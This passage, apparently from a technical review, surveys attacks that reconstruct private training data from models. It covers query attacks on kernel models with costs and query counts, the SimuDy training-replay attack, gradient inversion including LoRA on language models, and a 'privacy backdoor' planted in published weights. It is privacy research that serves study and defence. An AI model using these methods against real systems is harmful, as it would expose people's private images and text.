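This counting works only if every query removes a degree of freedom, which is why the kernel must be analytic. Suppose a kernel were exactly zero beyond a distance of 1. A query farther than that from every training point would return zero, but it would not rule out the many wrong models that also return zero there. The Gaussian kernel is analytic everywhere. The Laplace kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖), is not analytic at its centre, where it has a sharp tip, and the theorem requires n extra queries to handle these tips.

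The second half of the proof uses strict positive definiteness. Two weighted sums of such a kernel can agree everywhere only if they have the same centres and multipliers.

A cubic polynomial kernel, (c + γ⟨x, x′⟩)³, fails this test. With single numbers as inputs, the training points 0, 2 and 4 with multipliers 1, 6 and 1 give exactly the same function as the points 1 and 3 with multipliers 4 and 4, so even unlimited queries could not tell the two training sets apart. Wynne explains that, in general, polynomial features preserve only a few moments of the data, which are sums of powers such as Σ xᵢ and Σ xᵢ², while the Gaussian kernel preserves essentially all of them. In the example, the weighted sums of x⁰, x¹, x² and x³ are 8, 16, 40 and 112 for both sets. The example shows that the guarantee fails, but it doesn't predict what happens in practice, because photographs are unlikely to match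 this exactly.

Ordinary ReLU networks have no comparable guarantee, since Refael and colleagues proved that the equations behind the margin-based attack have infinitely many solutions.

### How many queries does that take?

A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, so the bound for 500 candidates is 500 × 3,074, or about 1.54 million queries. This is almost the same as nd, the number of weights that Iurada and colleagues found necessary in random-features models. Each weight or query answer gives the attacker one equation, and the attacker needs roughly one equation per unknown.

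The bound ignores the fact that a ten-class model returns ten numbers per query. If all ten are informative, the attacker has n(d + C) unknowns for C outputs and gets C equations per query, so about

n(d + C)/C

queries should be enough. For 500 CIFAR10 images and ten outputs, this is 500 × 3,082/10, or about 154,000. Barzilai and colleagues offer this figure as a heuristic and have not proved it.

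The experiments used 500,000 queries for CIFAR10, less than a third of the proven requirement but over three times the heuristic one. Reconstructions improved fairly steadily as the number of queries grew, with no sharp threshold.

The theorem also doesn't establish how hard it is to reach zero loss, or how close the candidates are to the training points when the loss is small but not zero. Barzilai and colleagues leave that to future work. In an actual attack, the search is more likely to fail than the uniqueness guarantee.

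### What the queries recovered

In the CIFAR10 experiments, Barzilai and colleagues attacked kernel regression models trained on 500 images. Most of the queries came from CIFAR-5M, a set of about six million artificial images that resemble CIFAR10. The researchers chose training images that the CIFAR-5M generator was not trained on, so the queries could not contain copies of them. A typical attack ran for 300,000 steps and took about 11 hours on one NVIDIA H100 graphics card, although shorter runs also gave decent results.

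In the table, "matched" is the share of training images with a mutual nearest neighbour among the reconstructions, and "good match" also requires a DSSIM below 0.3.

| Kernel | Matched | Good match | Median DSSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 81.2% | 77.0% | 0.154 |
| Gaussian | 67.8% | 62.2% | 0.232 |
| Cubic polynomial | 26.0% | 24.2% | 0.329 |
| Neural tangent kernel | 23.2% | 4.6% | 0.379 |

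The first two kernels, which the theorem covers, gave by far the best results. Few images matched under the cubic kernel, but nearly all of those matches were good.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes an infinitely wide network, did worst even though its attack ran for a million steps. Ambiguity in brightness may be part of the reason. The version used here corresponds to a ReLU network without biases, so an image and a fainter copy with a larger multiplier have the same effect on its output. DSSIM penalises errors in brightness and contrast, so some recognisable images could score as poor matches, but this wouldn't explain why so few images matched at all.

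The experiments on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, used 500 training images, 162,770 queries and 40 outputs, one for each labelled attribute of a face.

| Kernel and method | Matched | Good match | Median DSSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, regression | 81.2% | 57.0% | 0.289 |
| Gaussian, regression | 57.4% | 40.4% | 0.338 |
| Laplace, SVM | 25.0% | 1.8% | 0.390 |
| Gaussian, SVM | 50.8% | 3.4% | 0.381 |

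Barzilai and colleagues conclude from their CIFAR10 runs that there is no clear difference between attacking regression models and SVMs. The results on faces suggest there is a difference, since the attack produced a good match for over half of the training images from one regression model but for under 4% from either SVM. Multipliers of zero probably aren't the main reason for the gap, because a face stays hidden only if its multiplier is zero for all 40 attributes. The search may just be harder for SVMs, so the low match rate is weak evidence that they are safe.

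### Kernels that are too wide or too narrow

The parameter γ sets how quickly a kernel value falls with distance, and it is 0.5 in the one-point example. The table shows the results of the same attack, with the same two queries, for different values of γ when the server rounds its answers to two decimal places. The true training point is 2.

| γ | Answer at 0 | Answer at 1 | Attacker's estimate of x |
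|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.82 | 1.99 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | None |

A very wide kernel gives nearly the same value for every query, so small errors overwhelm the differences that reveal the training data. A very narrow kernel is nearly zero except close to a training point, so queries that land elsewhere reveal almost nothing. With exact arithmetic, the attack would work in both cases.

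Barzilai and colleagues saw this pattern on CIFAR10 when they varied γ for the Laplace kernel from 0.01 to 0.3. Reconstructions were best in the middle of the range and got worse towards both ends. They expect that choosing extreme values would give developers little protection, because those values also make predictions poor. At one extreme the function is nearly constant and can't separate classes, and at the other it is made of spikes and gives no useful predictions for new inputs.

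### Guessing the number of training images

An attacker usually doesn't know how many training images there are. Barzilai and colleagues repeated the attack on the Laplace kernel with different numbers of candidates while the training set stayed at 500 images. They report percentages of the training images or of the candidates, whichever are fewer. Converted to numbers of images, the results are:

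| Candidates | Training images matched | Good matches |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 250 | 203 |
| 400 | 329 | 286 |
| 500 | 406 | 385 |
| 600 | 461 | 456 |
| 700 | 483 | 483 |

Using fewer candidates than training images still gave many good matches, and using more gave better results than using the exact number. A likely reason is that random starting points are unevenly spread, and extra candidates make it more likely that one ends up near each training image.

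Wen and colleagues require an attack's output to be the same size as the training set. By that standard, the 96.6% success rate (483 of 500) slightly overstates the attack's success, because the attack produced 700 candidates and the evaluation used the training set to discard the 217 that were not good matches. That surplus is still far smaller than in the work of Haim and colleagues, who searched 100,000 outputs for matches to 500 images.

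### Searching through an image decoder

An attacker needs more queries when each image has more values, so describing images with fewer numbers saves queries. One way to do this is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a collection of images varies most. The attacker then searches only among images described by the top few directions. In tests with 100 training images, reducing the dimension by some factor let the attacker reduce queries by a similar factor at about the same quality. Tansley and colleagues found the same kind of saving in the number of weights an attacker needs.

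A stronger version of the attack uses the decoder of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images into short codes and reconstruct the images from those codes. The attacker searches over codes instead of pixels, and the decoder turns each code into a candidate image. Barzilai and colleagues used a small public decoder derived from the one in Stable Diffusion 3.

This let them attack models trained on 128 × 128 pixel faces, which have 49,152 values each. The heuristic would require about 615,000 queries without the decoder, nearly four times as many as they had. Using the decoder, they found good matches for 78.6% of the faces under the Laplace kernel and 58.6% under the Gaussian kernel. Both figures are higher than those for 64 × 64 pixel faces without a decoder.

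The decoder improved structure more than pixel accuracy. For the Laplace kernel, the median pixel distance rose from 10.4 to 19.0, but an image with four times as many pixels has twice the distance for the same average error, so the error per pixel hardly changed. A decoder also tends to produce plausible faces whatever code it receives, so a convincing result gives an attacker weaker evidence of success.

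### Are kernels more exposed than neural networks?

Barzilai and colleagues compared their results with attacks that read a model's weights. All the models in the table were trained on 500 CIFAR10 images.

| Target | What the attacker has | Candidates | Matched | Good match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, margin-based attack | Final weights | 1,000 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Network of width 4,096 | Starting and final weights | 1,000 | 95.2% | 94.4% |
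| Approximate Gaussian kernel | Weights | 1,000 | 46.2% | 42.8% |
| Gaussian kernel | Answers | 500 | 67.8% | 62.2% |
| Laplace kernel | Answers | 500 | 81.2% | 77.0% |
| Laplace kernel | Answers | 700 | 96.6% | 96.6% |

They call the settings incomparable and present the network results only as a rough baseline, because the settings differ in the kind of model attacked, the information the attacker has, and the number of candidates. The 2.0% for the margin-based attack may also be too low. Buzaglo and colleagues recovered 101 of 500 images from their own ten-class network, although they counted more generously.

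The closest comparison is between the attacks on the two Gaussian models. The attack of Loo and colleagues needs an explicit list of features, so Barzilai and colleagues replaced the kernel's infinite list with 400,000 random features that approximate the same kernel. With ten outputs, this attack had four million weights to match, while the query attack had five million answers. The query attack did considerably better, but the two attacks had different targets and search methods, so the result doesn't show that answers reveal more than weights.

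It also doesn't follow that an attacker can reconstruct training images by querying an ordinary network. An attacker with a wide network's weights recovered 94.4% of its training images, compared with only 4.6% for an attacker querying the NTK, the network's theoretical counterpart. The two models differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

An attacker could first try to recover a network's weights from its outputs and then run a weight-based attack on them. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025) shows how hard the first step can be. An existing method had recovered networks with up to 256 hidden neurons, using 60,000 queries based on MNIST digits. With the same number of queries, it failed on a network with 512 hidden neurons and about 407,000 parameters. The copies fitted the recorded outputs well but had the wrong weights,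 so an attacker couldn't tell from a low loss whether the recovery had worked.

### What the attacker has to know

The search in step 4 uses the target's kernel, so the attacker needs to know its formula and the value of γ. Developers often choose γ by trying a standard range of values, so it is possible to guess. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* describes how to check a guess by fitting a model for each possible setting and comparing its predictions with recorded answers left out of the fitting. The attacker can reuse the same answers for every guess, so testing more guesses takes more computing time but no more queries.

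In practice, the attacker also needs inputs close enough to the training data to produce useful answers, although in theory almost any random inputs would work. If the attacker in the one-point example queries −3 and −2 instead of 0 and 1, the answers are about 0.00001 and 0.001, which both become zero when rounded to two decimal places. Barzilai and colleagues used images that closely resembled the training data. Such images are easy to find for everyday objects or celebrity faces, but may be much harder to find for a rare type of medical scan.

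Finally, the model has to return numbers. Many SVM programs return only the predicted class. The 2016 experiments copied Gaussian-kernel SVMs under this restriction and reached over 99% agreement with the originals, using about 2,050 queries on average. But each copy was a new SVM trained on the attacker's queries, so its centres were those queries and did not reveal the original's training points.

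### Would a real service answer that many queries?

Commercial image services allow enough queries for the attack. Google Cloud lets a customer submit 1,800 images a minute for labelling by default. Its *Vision API Product Search pricing* gives a rough guide to the price. The first 1,000 images are free, and further images cost $4.50 per thousand up to five million. Neither service is known to be a kernel method, so these figures only indicate what a similar service might allow.

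| Queries for 500 CIFAR10 images | Time at 1,800 a minute | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 154,000 (heuristic) | 1.4 hours | $690 |
| 500,000 (used in the experiments) | 4.6 hours | $2,250 |
| 1.54 million (proven bound) | 14 hours | $6,900 |

The limited precision of the answers may be a greater obstacle. In 2016, Amazon's prediction service returned 16 significant digits and BigML's returned five decimal places. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, rounding the answers of softmax regression models to four or five decimal places had no effect on copying the models, but rounding to two or three made the copying less successful. Those models had at most 650 unknown parameters, while the attack on 500 CIFAR10 images had about 1.54 million unknowns. Rounding could therefore hinder reconstruction more, especially with a wide kernel, where the useful differences between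 answers are small.

The major prediction services also did not offer kernel logistic regression in 2016, so the attack applies less often than the small number of queries it needs might suggest.

For larger training sets, computation would become a problem before the price of queries did. With 50,000 CIFAR10 images and ten outputs, the heuristic gives 15.4 million queries, which would take about six days and cost roughly $41,000 at the same rates. But compared with 500 images, the attacker would also need 100 times as many candidates, and a single pass over the answers would require 10,000 times as many kernel values. Barzilai and colleagues ran all their attacks on one graphics card and think far larger ones are possible, but nobody knows whether the search still finds the training images at that size.

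## Do the attacks work on deep and fine-tuned networks?

Few developers use kernel methods or extremely wide networks for images today. More often they download a pretrained deep network and fine-tune it on their own data. This helps an attacker because the starting weights are often public and the private dataset is often small. Loo and colleagues call fine-tuning on a few images per class "an easy target".

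Some developers fine-tune every weight in the network. Others keep the downloaded network fixed and train only a small new *head*, one or more layers that turn the network's output into class scores. The private images then affect only the head.

### An early test on a fine-tuned ResNet

Loo and colleagues tried their attack on ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers and skip connections. They fine-tuned public weights, trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, on three small datasets: 200 bird photographs, one per species; 200 CIFAR-100 images, two per class; and 50 CIFAR-10 images, five per class. The attack recovered some of these images with limited quality. The published examples are the best reconstructions, so readers can't tell from them what share of each dataset leaked.

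The attack assumes that each image's gradient stays almost constant during training. Loo and colleagues cite evidence that this is roughly true late in fine-tuning. In *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 100 CIFAR10 images and compared the direction of each image's gradient at different points in training, using a score that equals 1 if the direction never changes. Fully connected networks scored 0.93 at width 1,000 and 0.95 at width 4,000, but ResNet-18 scored only 0.60. Gradients at the starting or final weights therefore poorly explain how a ResNet reached its final weights.

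### Recovering images from one training step

Gradient inversion avoids this problem because it deals with a single step, and the attacker knows the weights at which that step began. Consider one neuron in the first layer of a fully connected network, with weighted sum h = ⟨w, x⟩ + b. If δ is the rate at which the loss changes with h, one image x produces the gradients

∂L/∂w = δx and ∂L/∂b = δ.

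Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the image. For an image with pixel values (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) and δ = −0.4, the gradients are (−0.08, −0.2, −0.32) and −0.4, and dividing them returns the exact pixel values.

A step that uses several images adds their gradients together. If a second image, (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), has the same δ, the division returns the average of the two, (0.4, 0.3, 0.6). The attacker then has to search for the separate images. They start with dummy images, compute the gradient these would produce at the known weights, and adjust the pixels until it matches the real gradient. Tian and colleagues trace this method to work from 2019. Later versions compare the gradients' directions instead of the distance between them, and favour smooth images. One of these versions recovered some images from steps that used up to 48 images.

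Fine-tuning takes many such steps, and the attacker may know the weights at the start and the end but not in between.

### Replaying the training run

Tian and colleagues fill this gap with SimuDy, an attack that simulates the network's training. It trains a copy of the network from the same starting weights on dummy images, then adjusts the images until the copy's final weights are close to the real network's.

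For example, take a model with two weights, u and v, that outputs u · v · x. The weights start at u = 1 and v = 0. The developer trains the model for two steps on one example, x = 1 with label 1, using the loss ½(uvx − 1)² and a step size of 0.5. The first step raises v to 0.5 but leaves u unchanged, because the gradient for u is proportional to v, which is 0. The second step changes both weights, to u = 1.125 and v = 0.75.

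At the starting weights, the gradient for u is zero whatever the input, so no weighted sum of starting gradients can explain why u rose. An attacker who knows the label and step size can instead replay both steps with different guesses:

| Guess for x | Final u | Final v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.109 | 0.672 |
| 1.0 | 1.125 | 0.750 |
| 1.2 | 1.101 | 0.768 |

Only x = 1 gives both of the real final weights.

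For a full network, the attack works as follows:

1. Fill the dummy images with random noise and give each class an equal number of them.
2. Divide the images at random into batches.
3. Train a copy of the network on these batches from the starting weights θ₀, for as many passes over the data as the developer made. Call the final weights θ̂.
4. Compare the simulated change θ̂ − θ₀ with the real change θ − θ₀.
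5. Calculate how each pixel affected θ̂, adjust the pixels to bring the two changes closer, and return to step 3.

The loss is

−⟨θ − θ₀, θ̂ − θ₀⟩ / (‖θ − θ₀‖ ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖) + a · TV.

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two changes, which equals 1 when they point the same way. TV (*total variation*) measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the constant a sets how strongly the attack favours smooth images.

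Step 5 is the expensive one. A pixel affects the first update directly, and that update changes the weights at which the network computes every later gradient. Let J_k describe how the weights after k steps respond to small changes in the pixels. It starts at zero and follows

J_{k+1} = J_k − η(H_k J_k + G_k).

G_k describes how the pixels directly affect the current gradient, and H_k describes how the weights affect it. In the two-weight example, at the guess x = 0.8, the final J is (0.144, 0.52). Raising the guess by 0.01 would raise u by about 0.0014 and v by about 0.0052. Both are too low, so the attacker should raise the guess. For millions of weights, software gets the same information by working backwards through the simulated run, which requires storing a record of every step in memory.

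SimuDy also limits the size of each simulated gradient, because noise images can produce gradients large enough to disrupt the run. On 20 images, the average SSIM was 0.314 when the loss used cosine similarity and 0.244 when it used ordinary distance. Dropping the smoothness term lowered the average from 0.314 to 0.184, and making the term too strong blurred the images. An attacker would have to choose the term's strength without these scores, because computing them requires the original images.

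### What SimuDy recovered

Tian and colleagues first attacked a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on 100 CIFAR10 images. Their attack, SimuDy, reached an average SSIM of 0.337, compared with 0.138 for the attack of Loo and colleagues and 0.143 for that of Buzaglo and colleagues. The attack of Loo and colleagues does much better on wider networks than on this one.

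The main target was a ResNet-18 that started from public weights and was then trained on a few CIFAR10 images. The table gives average SSIM scores, along with SimuDy's memory use and running time on one consumer graphics card.

| Training images | SimuDy | Loo and colleagues | Buzaglo and colleagues | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.314 | – | 0.048 | 4.3 GB | 1.1 hours |
| 50 | 0.198 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 10.5 GB | 6.1 hours |
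| 80 | 0.217 | 0.046 | 0.025 | 15.7 GB | 12.8 hours |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.027 | 19.0 GB | 13.7 hours |
| 120 | 0.120 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 22.3 GB | 15.4 hours |

SimuDy performs clearly better at every size. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the attack of Buzaglo and colleagues was at a disadvantage, since it needs either weight decay or very small starting weights.

It is less clear how many images SimuDy recovered. Tian and colleagues judge that it reconstructed nearly all of the 20 and 50 images with high quality, and about 80 of the 120. But the average SSIM scores are well below 0.4, the usual threshold for a good reconstruction. If no image scored below zero, at most 36 of the 120 images could reach that threshold with an average of 0.12. A recognisable picture can score low on SSIM because its colours are wrong or its background is noisy, so the visual judgement may be fair.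 However, the count of 80 isn't comparable with counts from studies that apply the threshold.

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, or roughly 30 for every pixel value in 120 CIFAR10 images. A shortage of equations is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in quality, and the search is a more likely cause. Memory also limits the attack. Each additional image takes about 180 MB, and the run with 120 images nearly filled the GPU's 24 GB. At the same rate, 1,000 images would need around 180 GB.

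The background of an image seems harder to recover than the main object. When the search started from a photograph of a white dog instead of noise, it recovered the right cat but left the background too bright. Tian and colleagues suggest that changes in the background barely affect a classifier's gradients. Runkel and colleagues, who also reconstruct data with a search over datasets that includes a training run, found that their results depended heavily on the starting images.

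### When the attacker doesn't know the training settings

The simulation needs a step size, a batch size and a number of images, but the batch size mattered little. For a ResNet-18 trained on 60 images in batches of 20, SimuDy worked about equally well when the attacker assumed batches of 12, 20 or 32, as long as the step size suited the assumed batch size. Larger batches mean fewer updates per pass over the data, and a larger step size can make up for that.

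The attacker finds a suitable step size by trying several and comparing their losses. Runs with lower losses after only 50 rounds of adjusting the images went on to give better reconstructions. The attacker can therefore abandon poor settings early, without seeing any training images.

Tian and colleagues also varied the number of dummy images for a network trained on 40 images. With only 20 dummy images, the mismatch between the simulated and real changes stayed around 0.2, whereas it always fell below 0.1 for good reconstructions. Some of the results blended several training images, such as two frogs. With 60 dummy images, the mismatch fell to about 0.08, and 40 of them matched the training set with an average SSIM of 0.230.

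The 20 surplus images had less effect on the simulated training. Their gradients, added up over the run, had lengths between 0.22 and 0.84, compared with 1.12 to 1.95 for the matched images. Since the ranges don't overlap, an attacker could have discarded the surplus images in this case. It is unknown whether the ranges would also be separate in other networks.

### Transformers and text

SimuDy also gave recognisable results on a larger ResNet-50 and on 64 × 64 pixel images. The most demanding image test used a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and adds a learned *position embedding* to each. To help put the patches in the right places, Tian and colleagues added a loss term that compares the real and simulated changes in these embeddings. They reconstructed ten ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels.

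The text attack targeted TinyBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Five of the 15 published reconstructions match the original sentence word for word. Most of the others contain many of the right words in the wrong order. For example, "Andy promised that we would go" became "we promised that andy would go", which exposes the name but changes who made the promise.

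### Recovering images from a trained head

In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024), Oz, Yehudai and colleagues attacked models built by training only a new head on top of a public network. The attacker needs the public network and the head's final weights, but not its starting weights.

The public network F turns each image s into an *embedding* F(s), a list of 768 numbers, and the head learns to classify these lists. The attack therefore has two stages. It applies the margin-based attack of Haim and colleagues to the head, with embeddings in place of images. It then looks for an image whose embedding points in the same direction as a recovered embedding x̂:

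maximise ⟨F(s), x̂⟩ / (‖F(s)‖ ‖x̂‖).

Working with embeddings greatly reduces the number of values to recover in the first stage. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so 100 images have about 15 million, but their embeddings contain only 76,800 numbers. The heads had one hidden layer of 500 neurons and, in the two-class experiments, about 385,000 weights, five times the number of values to recover.

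Oz and colleagues tested four public transformers: ViT, DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP. They trained two-class heads with weight decay on 100 photographs of either food or animals and plants. Seven of the eight classifiers were more than 95% accurate on new images, far better than the small networks in earlier experiments. Many reconstructions clearly resembled particular training photographs in content. The attack also worked with four and ten classes.

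Of the public networks, ViT and DINO gave the best pictures, and DINOv2 was harder to invert. For CLIP, Oz and colleagues used an image generator that takes CLIP embeddings as input. It produced natural-looking pictures even when the recovered embedding was poor, and some of these shared little more than a class with the training image. The generator also needed the correct length for each embedding, which the researchers took from the training data.

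The second stage, which turns embeddings back into images, probably causes much of the loss of detail. When Oz and colleagues inverted the *true* embeddings, the resulting images differed from the original photographs, and some of the attack's reconstructions looked more like these imperfect images than like the photographs. Better inversion methods could therefore improve the attack without recovering anything more from the head.

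The second stage is also slow, taking about 30 minutes per image. The first stage produced 25,000 to 50,000 candidates per model, and in the main experiments the researchers used the training embeddings to choose the best 40. They also tried grouping similar candidates, which requires no training data.

This attack did not need networks trained far longer than usual, as some earlier attacks did. For a DINO model trained on food photographs, the number of well-recovered embeddings began to level off after about 2,000 steps, while accuracy on new images kept rising until step 10,000. A developer who stopped training when accuracy stopped improving would therefore still have produced a vulnerable model.

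The attack struggled with single-layer heads, and convolutional networks were harder to invert than transformers. Oz and colleagues did not attempt full fine-tuning.

### An attacker who knows only the kind of data

Maciazek and Allison succeeded in both of the cases that gave Oz and colleagues trouble. Their reconstructor network learns from millions of shadow models, which takes far more preparation but doesn't rely on a margin or on weight decay. The public networks were all convolutional, and two of the three heads were a single layer:

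| Private images | Public network | Previous task | New layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | VGG-11, scaled down | Handwritten letters | 10 outputs |
| CIFAR10 | EfficientNet-B0 | CIFAR-100 | 10 outputs |
| CelebA faces, 64 × 64 | WideResNet-50 | 40 attributes of a face | 4 neurons and 1 output |

The face experiment is less realistic than the other two. The public network was trained on 200,000 CelebA images, nearly the whole collection, so its training data probably already included the "private" faces.

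The CIFAR10 heads had few weights for the amount of training data they leaked. EfficientNet-B0 normally passes 1,280 features to its last layer, so a head with ten outputs has about 12,800 weights, while even ten CIFAR10 images have 30,720 pixel values. Counting equations and unknowns, the weights alone are too few to determine all ten images. But the reconstructor has learned from other images what each class looks like, and it uses the weights to choose among plausible images.

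Such a reconstructor can also produce a convincing picture that owes little to the weights, which is why Maciazek and Allison report false-positive rates as well. Two versions of their CIFAR10 attack on ten training images show how much this matters:

| Reconstructor | Matches the training set | Matches an unrelated set |
|---|---|---|
| Told which class to reconstruct | 38.8% | 6.3% |
| Not told the class | 54.3% | 28.1% |

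The first version's reconstructions are about six times as likely to match the real training set as an unrelated one, compared with only about twice for the second version, even though the second has the higher success rate. Comparing against an unrelated set also matters for larger training sets. With 40 images in the face experiment, 34.1% of the reconstructions matched a training image under the ordinary threshold, but 10.2% matched an unrelated set.

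The attack can still work when some of its assumptions are wrong. A reconstructor built for ten digit classes also worked on classifiers trained to separate odd digits from even ones, with a success rate of 46.1% and a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Training the head with Adam instead of SGD lowered the success rate on digits from 63.6% to 44.3%. Differentially private training could stop the attack, but only by making the classifier much less accurate.

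No other study in this area, including those by Tian and colleagues and by Oz and colleagues, reports false-positive rates for comparable attacks on deep networks. These rates matter most when the search favours natural-looking images, as it does with the CLIP generator. SimuDy starts from noise and favours only smoothness, so a detailed match is less likely to be a coincidence.

### The scale reached by late 2026

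The table shows the largest experiments of each kind.

| Attack | What the developer trained | Training images | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzaglo and colleagues | Fully connected network, 132 million weights | 5,000 (32 × 32) | A few dozen |
| Tansley and colleagues | Fully connected networks with up to five layers | 100 (32 × 32) | Reasonable reconstructions of the set |
| Tian and colleagues | All of ResNet-18 | 120 (32 × 32) | About 80, judged by eye |
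| Tian and colleagues | Vision transformer | 10 (224 × 224) | All 10 |
| Oz and colleagues | Head on a fixed transformer | 100 (224 × 224) | Many of the best 40 recognisable |
| Maciazek and Allison | Head on a fixed convolutional network | 40 | A match in 4% to 5% of attempts, at 1% false positives |

Oz and colleagues also recovered some embeddings from heads trained on up to 2,000 images, but did not turn them into pictures. The benchmark of Wen and colleagues includes training sets of up to 20,000 images, but testing an attack on a larger set doesn't necessarily mean that it recovers more data. Deep-Leakage, one of the attacks in the benchmark, had an average SSIM of 0.037 on 100 images and 0.026 on 20,000.

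Work in 2026, such as Tansley and colleagues', has improved the theory and the search more than the scale of the attacks. Shen and colleagues' candidate-splitting method improves attacks that compare the weights with a weighted sum. SimuDy's loss does not have that form, so the method would need adapting before it could help with deep networks.

For language models, attacks on the weights mostly recover information about the training data rather than the data itself. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares a model before and after fine-tuning and selects public documents that would have changed it in a similar way. On a news classification task, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real training data. The selected text is a useful substitute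 for the private data, but the attacker doesn't learn what the private documents said. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mix of subject areas in the fine-tuning data of GPT-2, an early language model.

Access to individual training updates makes text much easier to recover. *MineGrad* (2026) applies gradient inversion to LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. For sequences of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), it recovered essentially all the tokens from three of the four language models tested and 93% to 95% from the fourth. The attack is a risk when people train a model together and share updates. The result doesn't show that someone who downloads only the finished LoRA matrices could recover the text.

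All of these attacks assume that nobody has tampered with the starting weights. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) considers an attacker who alters a pretrained model's weights before publishing it. When a developer fine-tunes the model, the altered weights capture individual training examples, which the attacker can then reconstruct with guaranteed success. The method also works on transformers, so a developer who downloads a model from an untrusted source faces a greater risk than the experiments on ordinary public models suggest.

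## How can an attacker tell a real training image from a false one?

An attack on a trained model produces a set of images and the loss they achieved. Researchers can compare these images with the training set, but an attacker can't. In 2022, Haim and colleagues wrote that it wasn't entirely clear why their search ended at real training images, since nothing guaranteed that their equations had only one solution. Refael and colleagues (ICLR 2026) proved that without prior knowledge there are infinitely many solutions, so even a perfect loss doesn't show that an image came from the training set.

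### Splitting one image into two

The attack rests on the stationarity equation, in which the weights equal a weighted sum of gradients, one per training image. Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and let neuron j have incoming weights w_j, bias b_j and outgoing weight a_j. If an image x activates the neuron, the gradient of the network's output has these entries:

- a_j x for the incoming weights
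- a_j for the bias
- ⟨w_j, x⟩ + b_j for the outgoing weight

If x doesn't activate the neuron, all three are zero. The list of neurons that an image activates is its *activation pattern*. As long as the pattern stays the same, every entry of the gradient is either constant or changes linearly with x. The gradient at the midpoint between two images with the same pattern is therefore the average of their gradients.

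Suppose x is a training image with multiplier 1, and x + v and x − v have the same activation pattern as x. Then

½∇Φ(θ; x + v) + ½∇Φ(θ; x − v) = ∇Φ(θ; x).

The attacker can replace x with these two false images, each with multiplier ½, without changing the weighted sum. The attacker can also merge two images x₁ and x₂ that have the same label and pattern, with multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, into the single image (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂)/(λ₁ + λ₂) with multiplier λ₁ + λ₂, and the sum again stays the same. Both operations also work in deeper ReLU networks, because the gradient still changes linearly with the image within a pattern.

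The smallest example is one neuron without a bias, trained on the single point (1, 0) with label +1. The maximum-margin solution is w = (1, 0) and a = 1, so the output is max(x₁, 0). The training point has multiplier 1. The table lists three pairs of false points to test, where each point has multiplier ½.

| False points | Weighted sum for w | Weighted sum for a | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) and (1, −5) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 and 1 |
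| (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| (3, 0) and (−1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 3 and 0 |

The points (3, 0) and (−1, 0) fail because (−1, 0) switches the neuron off. The points (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) reproduce the weights, but they are not on the margin, so an attacker who knew that the margin was 1 could reject them. The attack of Haim and colleagues doesn't check the margin. The points (1, 5) and (1, −5) would pass that check too, as would (1, a) and (1, −a) for any number a.

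### How far away can the false images be?

Refael and colleagues generalise this last case. If a network with one hidden layer has reached a KKT point and its training images do not span the whole input space, then for any distance r there is a set of false images that solves the equations perfectly, with every false image on the margin and more than r from every training image.

The proof uses the fact that each neuron's incoming weights are a weighted sum of training images. Any direction perpendicular to all the training images is therefore perpendicular to these weights too. Moving an image in that direction changes no neuron's input, so the activation pattern and the output stay the same however far the image moves. With 500 CIFAR10 training images, at least 3,072 − 500 = 2,572 independent directions have this property.

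Real training stops short of a KKT point, and a large dataset may span the whole space. Refael and colleagues therefore also proved an approximate version. Let ε be the distance between the actual weights and the weighted sum for the true images. Choose a direction v of length 1, and let γ be the largest inner product, in magnitude, between v and any training image. An image x can then move in either direction along v by at least

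min over j of |⟨w_j, x⟩ + b_j| / (ε + γ|a_j|Λ),

where Λ is the sum of all the multipliers. As long as both copies keep the original's classification, the false set fits the weights exactly as well as the true one. The numerator measures how close x is to switching a neuron on or off. If the smallest such value is 0.01 and γ is zero, the guaranteed distance is 0.1 when ε is 0.1, and 10 when ε is 0.001.

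An attacker might also know roughly how close the training images are to the margin, and could use that to reject false sets whose outputs are too far from it. Refael and colleagues show that splitting increases this distance by an amount that shrinks with ε and γ. If the network is well trained and its data are nearly flat in some direction, the attacker can therefore reject few false sets this way.

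### What happens when the search starts in the wrong place

These theorems prove that false solutions exist, but a search might still find the true one. To test this, Refael and colleagues placed 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions and labelled them by the sign of their first coordinate. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on these points for 500,000 passes, then ran the attack with candidates starting on spheres of various radii. An attacker who knows the scale of the data would start at radius 1.

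The further the starting radius was from the true one, the further the five best reconstructions were from the training points. Every run ended with almost the same loss, between 330 and 332, so an attacker could not have used the loss to tell which run came closest. A perfect solution, including the false ones in the theorem, would have a loss of zero, so none of these runs reached one. They do show that the search can stop in very different places that fit about equally well.

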